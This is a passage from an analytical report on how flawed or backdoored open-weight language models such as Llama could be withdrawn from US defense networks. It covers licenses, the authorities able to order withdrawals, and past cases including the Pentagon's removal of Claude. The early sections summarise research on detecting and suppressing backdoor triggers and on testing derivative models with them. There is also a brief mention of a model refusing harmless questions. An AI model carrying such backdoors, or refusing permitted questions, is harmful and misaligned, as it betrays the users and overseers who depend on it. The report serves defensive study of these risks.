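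*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports false alarms from another scanner. In an early trial on three backdoored and five clean models, it labeled clean models "suspicious". Those models showed anomalies, but not the kind of harmful action that would confirm a backdoor. A contractor that acted on every such label could withdraw many good models.

Hughes and colleagues compared several methods on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights, and none found every backdoor. The best method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments to see which caused the bad behavior most often. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The researchers had made sure that the trigger was among the candidates, and the method requires the tester to know which bad behavior to look for. Even then, some models were so easy to jailbreak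 that random words worked as well as the trigger.

In a recall, someone has usually found the flaw already, so checking a derivative is much easier than finding the first case. If the investigators know the trigger, they can try it on the derivative, but they have to try it enough times. If a backdoor works 7% of the time, ten attempts would miss it almost half the time. It takes 42 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming again that the attempts are independent.

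Knowing the trigger may also help with repairs. *LLM Forensics* (2026), an early study, tested a harmless backdoor that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly from activity inside the model, and suppressing some of that activity stopped the switch. The parts of the model that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so it took extra work to find the parts that did.

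Contractors could do these checks themselves only if someone told them the trigger. If the trigger leaked, anyone could use it against the copies still in service. Matsuoka compares a published trigger to a known vulnerability in widely deployed software, with the difference that quantized versions, other derivatives and offline copies may stay in use after the original is withdrawn.

### Which of the 112 files are unsafe?

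The low estimate for defense networks was 112 distinct files. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 112 are modified versions of one faulty base model and that the flaw survives in 30% of them. About 34 would be unsafe and 78 would be safe, but nobody would know which without testing all 112.

Testing ten of the files at random would very likely reveal the problem, since the chance that all ten would be safe is only about 2%. But the sample would contain only about three of the 34 unsafe files, and investigators would still have to find the rest.

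The 30% is illustrative, and the true figure would depend on how each contractor had changed the model. If the flaw was a weakness to jailbreaks, most of the 112 would probably still have it. If it was an ordinary backdoor, the quantized versions that nobody had fine-tuned would be the most worrying, because fine-tuning weakens such backdoors. A contractor with good lineage records could take those versions out of service immediately and test the rest. Without such records, it would have to treat every file the same way.

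The investigators would also have to decide what counts as a surviving flaw. A modified copy that responds to the trigger 7% of the time would pass a test that allowed a 10% failure rate, but few agencies would want it handling credentials.

If investigators knew the trigger, trying it 42 times on each of the 112 files would take 4,704 prompts, which is very little computing. Getting people with the right clearances to every network would take much longer. If they didn't know the trigger, a scanner that performed as well as Microsoft's did in its main test would find about 30 of the 34 unsafe files and leave four in service. It might well find fewer, because fine-tuning could make the memorized training examples harder to recover without fully removing the backdoor. An agency that could not accept that risk would have to withdraw all 112 files, including the 78 safe ones.

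## Who could order a withdrawal, and which copies would it reach?

An agency that decided to withdraw all 112 files could delete its own copies, but other agencies and companies would hold the rest. No single company or government office appears able to order every copy out of service. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) probably comes closest, and can issue directives covering the government's most sensitive systems. But the director has little authority over a contractor's ordinary office network, and would mostly have to rely on other people's statements that they had deleted a model.

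### Meta's Llama licenses

Meta can end a user's right to use Llama only on narrow grounds. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta terminate the agreement if the user breaks any of its terms. The user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". The license also ends automatically if the user files a lawsuit claiming that Llama infringes the user's own intellectual property.

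Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) contain the same termination clause. It also appears in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, Mitchell's (2024) comparison of two older licenses. The clause does not list the discovery of a flaw as a ground for termination, so a contractor that kept to the terms could go on using a version that Meta had declared dangerous.

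The licenses put the risk on the user. Meta supplies Llama "as is", without a warranty, and leaves users to decide whether it suits their purpose. Under these licenses Meta doesn't owe anyone a repair, a replacement or even a warning, whereas a car maker has to offer a free repair for a safety defect.

Meta has more legal power over contractors that never asked its permission than over those to which it granted an exception. A subcontractor that used Llama on a weapons program without an exception would be in breach of the license, which incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans military use, and Meta could terminate its license. A contractor with an exception would not be in breach. Meta may have reserved the right to cancel its exceptions, but it does not appear to have published the terms of any.

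It is also unclear how much a user would have to delete. "Llama Materials" means Meta's model and documentation, or any portion of them, but the user owns the derivatives it makes. If a contractor had fine-tuned Llama by training a separate file of add-on weights, it would have to delete the original but could probably keep the add-on, which doesn't work without the original. A fully fine-tuned model is a harder case because every weight may have changed. Meta could argue that the model still contains a portion of Llama, and the contractor could cite the clause that gives it ownership of derivatives. The California courts, which have exclusive jurisdiction, might take years to decide.

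The license's labeling rules could be more useful in a recall than its termination clause. Anyone who passes on a copy of Llama must include a "Notice" text file with a standard sentence naming the version. A contractor could search its servers for that sentence and find copies whose hashes had changed. Meta also requires products that contain Llama to display "Built with Llama". However, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, says almost no one complies with labeling rules of this kind, so the notice files may often be missing too.

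Meta could not enforce a termination by technical means. A downloaded model runs without any connection to Meta, so the company would need the user's cooperation or a court order.

### Apache 2.0 and Muse Spark Open

OpenAI doesn't have even this limited power over gpt-oss, which it released under Apache 2.0. That license gives users perpetual, irrevocable copyright permission as long as they meet a few conditions, such as keeping the required notices. If OpenAI found a backdoor in gpt-oss-20b, it could ask EdgeRunner to stop using the model EdgeRunner derived from it, but it could not revoke the company's right to use that model.

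Meta chose the same license for Muse Glimmer. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), the company trained Glimmer to imitate the outputs of its larger Muse Spark model. If Meta found that Glimmer had acquired a harmful behavior from Muse Spark, it could switch off its Muse Spark service that day, but everyone who had downloaded Glimmer could lawfully keep using it.

Muse Spark Open has a more restrictive license. Lambert reports that its terms extend to derivatives and to the model's outputs, which may give Meta a firmer claim on modified versions than it has with Llama. But he calls the license unproven in court and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Meta did not say in its release post whether it could end a license because of a safety flaw.

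Meta will have separate contracts with some of the companies that host Muse Spark Open. Riley reports that Meta requires one from any firm that charges for access to a hosted copy, once the firm's gross revenue exceeds $20 million in a 12-month period. Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month. Those contracts could require hosts to switch the model off at Meta's request, but they would not cover a contractor that runs its own copy for its own work.

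### Download sites

A developer can still try to prevent new copies of a model when it cannot take back existing ones, but it may have to ask several companies to help. Meta names 12 companies that host or distribute Llama and says there are "many others".

A takedown mainly affects people installing the model for the first time. Meta says Apple's MLX software, for example, fetches Muse Spark Open directly from Hugging Face. If the files were gone, a new installation would fail, but a Mac that already had the weights would keep running them.

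Hugging Face would also have to find the versions that other users had uploaded, many of which have no base-model label. If a site required people to log in to download the model, it could contact the account holders. But an account holder might be an engineer who had since left the contractor, and the site could not tell who had the file now.

A site has some reason to keep a withdrawn model's weights and page. Investigators need the original weights to check whether a suspect model derives from them, and contractors need somewhere to read the warning. The site could block ordinary downloads, give investigators access on request, and put the warning at the top of the page.

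### Cloud hosts

Suppose Amazon learns that a Llama model available on its government cloud has a backdoor. What Amazon can do depends on how each contractor uses the model:

| What the contractor has done | What Amazon could do |
|---|---|
| Sent requests to a copy that Amazon runs | Switch off that copy for every customer |
| Rented servers and loaded its own copy | Stop the servers, along with everything else on them, if it knows the model is there |
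| Downloaded the weights from Amazon's catalog to its own data center | Remove the catalog entry and warn the customer |
| Copied the weights from a rented server to an air-gapped network | Warn the customer, who may be the only one who knows about the copy |

Amazon could withdraw the model precisely and immediately only in the first case. In the second, it may not be able to see what the customer has stored, because Pentagon customers can hold their own encryption keys. Stopping a whole server could also interrupt a military program that has nothing to do with Llama, so Amazon would probably want the agency's agreement first.

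Meta notes that hosts may set additional terms for their services. A customer's contract with Amazon might therefore give the customer time to find a replacement, even if Meta wanted the model withdrawn immediately.

### The contractor and the authorizing official

The contractor has the most direct control, because it has the file. It can take the model out of service, delete it and check its own machines. It can also use its contracts to make its direct subcontractors do the same, but it has no contract with firms two levels down and may not know of them.

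Sometimes even the company that supplied a derivative has no right to withdraw it. Agencies that use Palantir's Nemotron engine own the weights they train. Palantir could advise an agency to delete those weights, and could perhaps stop supporting the product, but the agency would decide whether to delete them.

A government authorizing official decides whether a system is secure enough to operate, and can later withdraw that approval. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency generally fills this role for the classified systems that contractors run for the Pentagon. Unlike Meta or Amazon, an authorizing official can demand evidence that a contractor has removed a model.

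The official approves a whole system, and the paperwork for a logistics program may not mention that it contains Llama. Withdrawing approval would shut down the whole program, so an official would have good reason to set a deadline for replacing the model and let the program run in the meantime. Officials responsible for other systems with the same model might set different deadlines or never hear of the problem.

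### Supply-chain orders

Congress created a broader power in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* lets a council of federal agencies recommend exclusion orders, which bar a company or product from government purchases, and removal orders, which require agencies to remove a product from their information systems.

Three officials decide whether to act on a recommendation: the secretary of homeland security for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Issues Interim Rule Outlining Procedures Relating to Excluded Covered Articles*, 2023). The affected company has 30 days to respond to the recommendation. The regulation, posted on FindLaw, also provides for court review of an order.

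Because the three decide separately, their rules can differ. If the director of national intelligence banned a model and the secretary of defense did not, a contractor might have to remove the model from its work for the CIA but could still use it for the Army.

In September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first public order, against Acronis AG, a company that makes backup and security software. The order covers intelligence contracts and systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a tightly controlled kind of classified intelligence, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). It took effect on July 11 but did not appear on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, until September 18, so a contractor that relied on the website would have learned of it almost ten weeks late.

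The order bars contractors from supplying Acronis products to covered agencies through new or modified contracts (Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025)). Other agencies can adopt the order, but it does not bind them automatically.

It is less clear whether such an order would reach copies on a contractor's own network. The law firm McCarter & English (2024) says these orders reach subcontractors at any tier and contractors' information systems. But the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, defines a removal order as applying to "executive agency information systems". On the narrower reading, a contractor might have to stop using a model for government work but could keep it on its own servers.

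The law was also written for a different problem, supply-chain risk, which mainly means sabotage or spying through a product. A planted backdoor fits that description much better than an honest training mistake. If Meta reported a flaw in its own model, officials would have to consider whether treating Llama as a supply-chain risk would discourage other developers from reporting flaws in theirs.

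Still, parts of the law would suit a recall. Officials can name a particular product, so an order could cover Llama 3.3 70B without affecting Meta's other software. They would need to state whether the order included derivatives, since Scale AI or EdgeRunner might reasonably regard a fine-tuned model as its own product. Agencies can also request exceptions, including when they have another way to reduce the risk. An agency might request an exception to keep a derivative that had passed repeated tests with the trigger.

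### The NSA director

The NSA director is also the National Manager for national security systems, which are government systems that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work. The role dates to a presidential directive of July 1990, and the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022) added to its powers. According to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *President Biden Signs Cybersecurity National Security Memorandum*, the change allowed the National Manager to give agencies binding instructions to deal with threats and vulnerabilities on these systems.

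President Trump set out the National Manager's role again in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. The National Manager can issue emergency directives and set technical standards, according to New Kerala's *Trump Memo Expands NSA Role in Defending US Government Cyber Networks* (2026).

For a recall, an emergency directive is better than three separate supply-chain orders. The NSA director could send one directive to the Army, the CIA and any civilian department that runs a classified system, without first waiting 30 days for a company to respond. A confirmed backdoor in a widely used model seems to be the kind of vulnerability that emergency directives are for. It is less clear that the director could use one against a model that gives overconfident medical advice.

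The directive would cover the Pentagon's IL6 clouds and some at IL5, which can hold unclassified national-security systems. Copies at IL2 or IL4 would generally be outside the directive. So would a contractor's internal tools, such as a coding assistant on its office network, unless the contractor was running them on an agency's behalf.

Agencies would also have to search for the copies themselves. The 2022 memorandum gave defense and intelligence agencies six months to identify systems with noncompliant encryption, according to SC Magazine's *NSA gains new cybersecurity authorities over national security systems*. Finding renamed derivatives of Llama could well be harder, because no complete inventory exists. When the agencies reported that they had finished, the NSA would have no independent list to check their reports against.

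### The Pentagon's central offices and Congress

The Pentagon's chief information officer can set rules for the department's networks. Before the NSA gained its own powers in 2022, the headquarters that defends those networks could already direct defense agencies to act, SC Magazine reported. Whoever runs GenAI.mil could also quickly remove a model from that platform, much as a commercial host could.

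Several Pentagon offices could tell a military unit to stop using a model, but none could tell the CIA to do so, because it is outside the Defense Department. The Pentagon has not finished defining each office's responsibilities for AI, so two offices might issue conflicting instructions, or each might wait for the other to act.

Congress has the widest authority. It could ban a named model from every agency and all contract work. But passing a law usually takes months, and the agencies would still have to find the copies. Congress could do more by acting before a flaw appears, for instance by passing the Banks–Gillibrand bill on security reporting by large AI contractors.

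The table compares what each party could do about self-hosted copies and hosted services:

| Party | Identify copies | Notify holders | Stop use | Replace the model | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Partners it knows about | Those partners, and readers of its website | Its own service; elsewhere by request, or under some licenses after a breach | Can release a new base model | Its own service |
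| Download site | Some accounts that downloaded the model | Those accounts | New downloads only | Can distribute the new version | That its own page is gone |
| Cloud host | Copies it runs | Its customers | Its hosted service, and rented servers at a cost | Within its own service | Its own service |
| Contractor | Copies on its machines, if its records are good | Its customers and direct subcontractors | Its own machines | Yes, after retraining and testing | Its own machines |
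| Authorizing official | Copies in the systems that official approves | The operators of those systems | Yes, by withdrawing approval | Can approve a replacement | Can demand evidence |
| Pentagon central offices | Can order a search | Military branches and defense agencies | Yes, on department systems | Can provide other models | Mostly from reports |
| NSA director | Can direct agencies to search | Agencies with national security systems | Yes, on those systems | Can set requirements for a replacement | Mostly from reports |
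| Director of national intelligence | Can ask intelligence agencies to search | Those agencies, and their contractors through a published order | Yes, for intelligence systems and contracts | Individual agencies would do this | Mostly from reports |
| Congress | Can require an inventory | By public hearing or law | By law, slowly | Can fund it | Through audits |

Only the contractor could carry out all five functions, and only on its own machines. The offices with wider authority would have to work through thousands of people like the contractor's system administrators. A recall would go much faster if those people already knew which models they had.

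### One notice, from Meta to an offline laptop

In one hypothetical case, a researcher discovers a trigger that makes Llama 3.3 70B write insecure code. A software integrator has fine-tuned a quantized copy of that model and sells the result under another name. A prime contractor has built the integrator's product into a maintenance system. One of its subcontractors has retrained the model on classified repair records and installed it on laptops in an air-gapped network.

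For the subcontractor to stop using the model, six things have to go right:

1. The researcher tells Meta, and Meta confirms the flaw and publishes a notice. The reporting address that Meta gives for problems with Llama 4 is a GitHub issue page, where anyone can read what people post. A careless report could give attackers the trigger before any contractor hears of it. The notice stops here if Meta cannot reproduce the problem or chooses to say nothing, since the license doesn't require a warning.
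2. The notice reaches the integrator. Meta can write to the partners it knows, but this integrator downloaded its copy from an account that repackages other developers' models. It will hear only if somebody there follows security news.
3. The integrator realizes that its own product is affected. If its records mention only "Llama", it will have to work out which version it used, perhaps by comparing weights.
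4. The integrator warns the prime contractor, which warns the subcontractor. The prime contractor may think of the product as maintenance software and not know that it contains a language model. The integrator may also worry about losing the contract.
5. Someone with the right clearance carries the notice and a test into the air-gapped network. The subcontractor's retraining may have weakened the backdoor without removing it. If the tester tries the trigger ten times and nothing happens, the subcontractor may wrongly conclude that its version is safe.
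6. The subcontractor and its government customer agree to take the laptops' model out of service. If mechanics rely on it every day and a replacement is three months away, the customer may accept the risk until then.

If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance that the subcontractor would stop using the model would be

$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

The NSA director could also warn the government customer directly, bypassing the integrator and the prime contractor. If this second route had a 50% chance of success and was independent of the first, the chance that at least one would work would rise to about 77%. The real improvement would be smaller, because both routes depend on the same test and on the same customer agreeing to switch off the model.

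Confirmation then has to get back to Meta. The subcontractor can tell its government customer that it has deleted the model, but if the system's existence is classified, the customer may not be free to tell the integrator or Meta. In that case, Meta couldn't tell whether the subcontractor had deleted the model or had never received the notice.

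## What happened when AI models were withdrawn in the past?

In 2026 the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, even though it knew who had supplied them. Meta and Microsoft had earlier tried to withdraw models that people had already downloaded, but could do little more than get web pages taken down.

| Case | Who ordered the withdrawal | Who held copies | How long it took | What remained |
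|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama, 2023 | Meta, through takedown requests | Anyone who had downloaded the leaked files | No end date | Private copies, which people kept sharing |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft | Anyone who had downloaded it before the removal | About a day for Microsoft's own pages | Copies that users had saved or uploaded again |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The president and the secretary of war | Companies that hosted it on government networks | About seven months | Contractors' use of Claude for other customers, and possibly some exempted military uses |

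None of these withdrawals followed the discovery of a dangerous flaw, so they are better evidence of how a withdrawal works than of how people would respond to an emergency.

### Llama and WizardLM-2

Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week after the launch, someone posted the weights as a BitTorrent download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files or helped people get them, but it could not get back the copies that people had already saved, even though those people had no license from Meta. A developer that has offered its model to everyone is in a weaker legal position than Meta was.

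The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 is closer to a product recall, because the developer acted voluntarily and for a safety reason. Researchers at Microsoft published the model in April 2024 and removed it about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copies, and some uploaded them again. Microsoft had released the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, so those people were entitled to keep using them.

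A missed test is also a weak reason to ask anyone to delete a model. Someone with a copy of WizardLM-2 knew only that Microsoft had not checked it for toxic output, and could reasonably have tested it themselves instead of deleting it.

In both cases, the developer was dealing with strangers who had no duty to respond. A military customer, by contrast, can order its own staff to stop using a model and write the same requirement into its contracts.

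### The order to remove Claude

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts how the talks broke down over those two restrictions.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Claude's removal over a policy dispute. The Pentagon had not found a fault in the model. Three days before the order, Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel the company to supply it without the restrictions. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

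On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Some civilian agencies acted within hours, according to records reviewed by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude that day, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems. The Department of Homeland Security planned to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall. A firewall can block a service that people reach over a network, but it would not stop someone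 from running a Llama model stored on a laptop.

The withdrawal was fast, but the health department announced that it would disable Claude before it had an inventory of where Claude was used. On March 2, after the announcement, it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, followed in early March with a memo that gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using Claude in their defense work by the same deadline.

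Davies allowed for exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit could apply only if it needed Claude for a critical national-security mission and had no workable alternative. It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Davies reserved these decisions for herself, and it is not publicly clear whether she granted any exemptions.

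### Who could switch Claude off?

The Pentagon had few companies to contact. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Palantir and Amazon Web Services had agreed in a 2024 deal to provide the platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude on classified networks. Claude was also the only model from the Pentagon's original suppliers in use on those networks, so staff did not have to work out which of several AI systems the order covered.

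Anthropic itself could not have switched off those copies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had justified the ban partly by warning that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It could not see what users typed, either. The government then stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

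Although Claude's weights have never been public, Anthropic had no more technical control over them on these networks than Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama. However, Anthropic could identify the customers and partners it had supplied. If it had discovered a dangerous flaw in Claude, it could have told them where the problem was, but it would have been up to them to stop using the model.

Anthropic could not have repaired the model remotely. The same evidence describes a deployed Claude model as static, so to correct it, Anthropic would have to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone can use it in operations. A fix for an open-weight model on a classified network would presumably face similar checks.

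### Why did the Pentagon need seven months?

Claude was part of working military systems, including Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology, according to *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (Jeans and Stone, Reuters, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

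The military was also using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarize them. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Claude's hosts could have switched it off on the first day with little technical difficulty, but analysts would have lost a tool they were using in the war.

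Some people lost access to Claude early anyway. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that staff were doing some tasks by hand that they had used Claude for, such as searching large datasets. One official called the change wasteful but said colleagues were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

A replacement also had to pass security reviews. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, said that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Users then had to learn the new model's faults. After months with Claude, they knew which prompts gave unreliable answers, but that knowledge would not necessarily apply to a model from OpenAI or Google.

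Joe Saunders, chief executive of the security contractor RunSafe, had told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished much sooner, perhaps because in Maven's case it kept the platform and changed only the model inside it. It also had new agreements with other AI suppliers from May. Even so, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

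### How the order reached contractors

Some contractors moved within days. Capital Brief described defense technology companies that were already replacing Claude in early March and were interpreting the ban strictly to protect their contracts. For others, the formal instructions took months to arrive. The dates below come mostly from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), which obtained several of the memos:

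| Date in 2026 | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announced the ban and a six-month limit, which would have ended on August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies gave the department 180 days, until September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies issued a nearly identical memo, which moved the deadline to September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issued its own order |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice |
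| August 1 | The laboratory's contractors had to report where they used Anthropic's products |
| September 1 | The laboratory's contractors had to have removed them |
| September 29 | The department-wide deadline expired |

By July 9, the Pentagon had used 98 of the 180 days in Davies's second memo. Some of the laboratory's contractors had heard about the deadline earlier, but any that first learned of it from this notice had 23 days to find every use of Claude and 54 days to remove it.

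That pace may be tolerable in a contract dispute. It would be far too slow for a backdoor whose trigger had leaked.

Finding every use was difficult because software companies build on one another's products. A contractor might buy a program for summarizing documents without knowing that it sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense notes that even taking an accurate inventory can be complex. Contractors reported their own results through an online form, so a company that had overlooked such a program could truthfully report finding nothing.

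A hosted model leaves some evidence of its use, because the software supplier pays for access and the program has to contact the server where the model runs. A program with its own copy of Llama might require neither, so the contractors' search for Claude was probably easier than a search for an open-weight model would be.

### The migration in September and October

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier and the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain what the 90% measured. If it was a share of users, for example, a few small but critical systems could have accounted for much of the remaining work.

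Michael also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo justifying the ban, so he had an interest in describing the change as a success. No published test appears to compare the analysts' work before and after the change.

BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The report appeared 220 days after Hegseth's order and six days after the final deadline. Its date is the best available estimate of when the migration ended, although use may have stopped a little earlier.

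The withdrawal seems to have been much more effective at stopping use than at verifying that no copies remained. A host can stop serving a model but keep its weights in storage, and Anthropic couldn't check for this because it had no access to the classified systems. The Pentagon relied at least partly on contractors' own reports about themselves.

The government still used some Anthropic products. News reports from April, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, said that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing the company's products. It is unclear whether the NSA was still using Mythos in October.

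### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

By late March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had blocked Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations while the case went on. Davies's April memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. She may have been trying to make the removal an ordinary choice of supplier so that it did not depend on the disputed designation. On August 27, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with the company.

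The second designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, stayed in force. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it, citing the active military conflict, and on September 25 the court upheld it (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). One of the three judges dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

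The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the government. That is a small sample, but it suggests the September decision may not be final.

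The California ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, because the judge accepted that the department could choose its own AI suppliers. Breaking Defense reported that by July the government had narrowed the ban so that it covered only work on defense contracts. A contractor could therefore remove Claude from an Air Force project and keep using it in work for a bank.

An engineer who later needed a model for a military project might copy a faulty open-weight model back from the contractor's commercial servers.

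### Which models count as DeepSeek?

The United States also prohibits DeepSeek models in defense systems and contracts. To find Claude, an official could start with a list of Anthropic's products and customers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor may have a copy of a DeepSeek model without ever having dealt with the company. Blocking DeepSeek's website and app would not reveal that copy.

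It can even be hard to say what counts as a DeepSeek model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own R1 model, a process called distillation. The base model is American, but a Chinese company did the last round of training.

Whether a prohibition reaches this model depends on how it defines the models it covers. Three possible definitions give different results:

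| Model | Covers models that DeepSeek developed | Covers models whose weights started at DeepSeek | Covers models trained on DeepSeek's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A contractor's fine-tuned version of R1 | Arguable | Yes | Only if the contractor used such outputs |
| A contractor's Llama, fine-tuned on R1's answers | No | No | Yes |

A definition based on the developer would seem to cover the distilled model, because DeepSeek fine-tuned and published it. It probably would not cover a contractor's own Llama model trained on the same answers, even if the two models behaved alike. A definition based on training data would cover both but would be hard to enforce, because contractors do not always disclose which models generated their training data.

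An inspector could also clear the distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, by mistake if a contractor had quantized it and saved it under another name. Comparing its weights with R1's would not show a shared origin, and comparing them with Llama's would suggest an ordinary Llama derivative. The inspector would have to compare them with the original distilled model's weights to recognize the model.

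## Is the lack of a recall a danger or an advantage?

Many military users want an open-weight model because its developer can't take it away. But the developer also couldn't withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Debates about open weights in defense are often about whether an unreliable supplier or an unreliable model is the bigger worry.

### The case for independence

Meta tells agencies that they keep "complete control over both the model and their data". According to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026), NVIDIA launched Nemotron 4 in December 2026 with a similar pitch, "own your own intelligence".

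Marks (2026), a retired major general who commanded the Army Intelligence Center, makes the military version of this argument in *There’s a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*. He warns that the provider of a closed model can change it or restrict access overnight, and argues that no commander would accept such a single point of failure in a weapon system or a communications network. The Pentagon's Emil Michael drew a related lesson from the dispute with Anthropic. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, quote him as saying that the military can't leave its rules and policies in one company's hands.

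The dispute is weaker evidence for open weights than it first appears. Claude is a closed model, yet Anthropic had no way to switch it off on the classified networks. Customers protect themselves against a sudden cutoff by running the model on machines the supplier doesn't control, which is possible with closed models too.

The customer still depends on the supplier for the next model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas made this point at a hearing in May, when he said it didn't really matter whether the court considered the current Claude or the one the Pentagon would need three months later. Users of open-weight models have a milder version of this problem. EdgeRunner can run gpt-oss-20b for as long as it likes, but it can't make OpenAI publish a successor.

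Holding a copy also prevents unannounced changes. An agency that tests a model in March will have the same weights in September, whereas closed models have sometimes drifted in performance, according to *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But a model that never changes also keeps its flaws. A developer that found a way to block a new jailbreak could protect every user of its hosted service overnight, using the same power that worries Marks.

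Marks complains that Anthropic's closed Fable 5 reportedly refused harmless questions, including basic ones about mitochondria. Open-weight models can be just as unhelpful, as EdgeRunner found with gpt-oss-20b, but EdgeRunner could retrain its copy without asking OpenAI. Another company could use the same freedom to remove a safeguard it should have kept.

The secrecy argument, which Kaplan used to promote Llama to the allies, is harder to dispute, but a developer that never sees the agencies' data doesn't see the model's failures either. If a hundred agencies used one hosted model, its developer might notice the same strange answer at several of them. If each agency ran its own copy, it might see the answer once and dismiss it as a fluke.

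CSIS also compares a model's weights to the technical data needed to service an aircraft. When the Army bought a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a company that would hand over that data. Access to a model's weights would similarly let an agency hire a different contractor to retrain it. This would help in a recall, because the agency would not have to wait for the company that built the original system.

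### Can outsiders find and fix the flaws?

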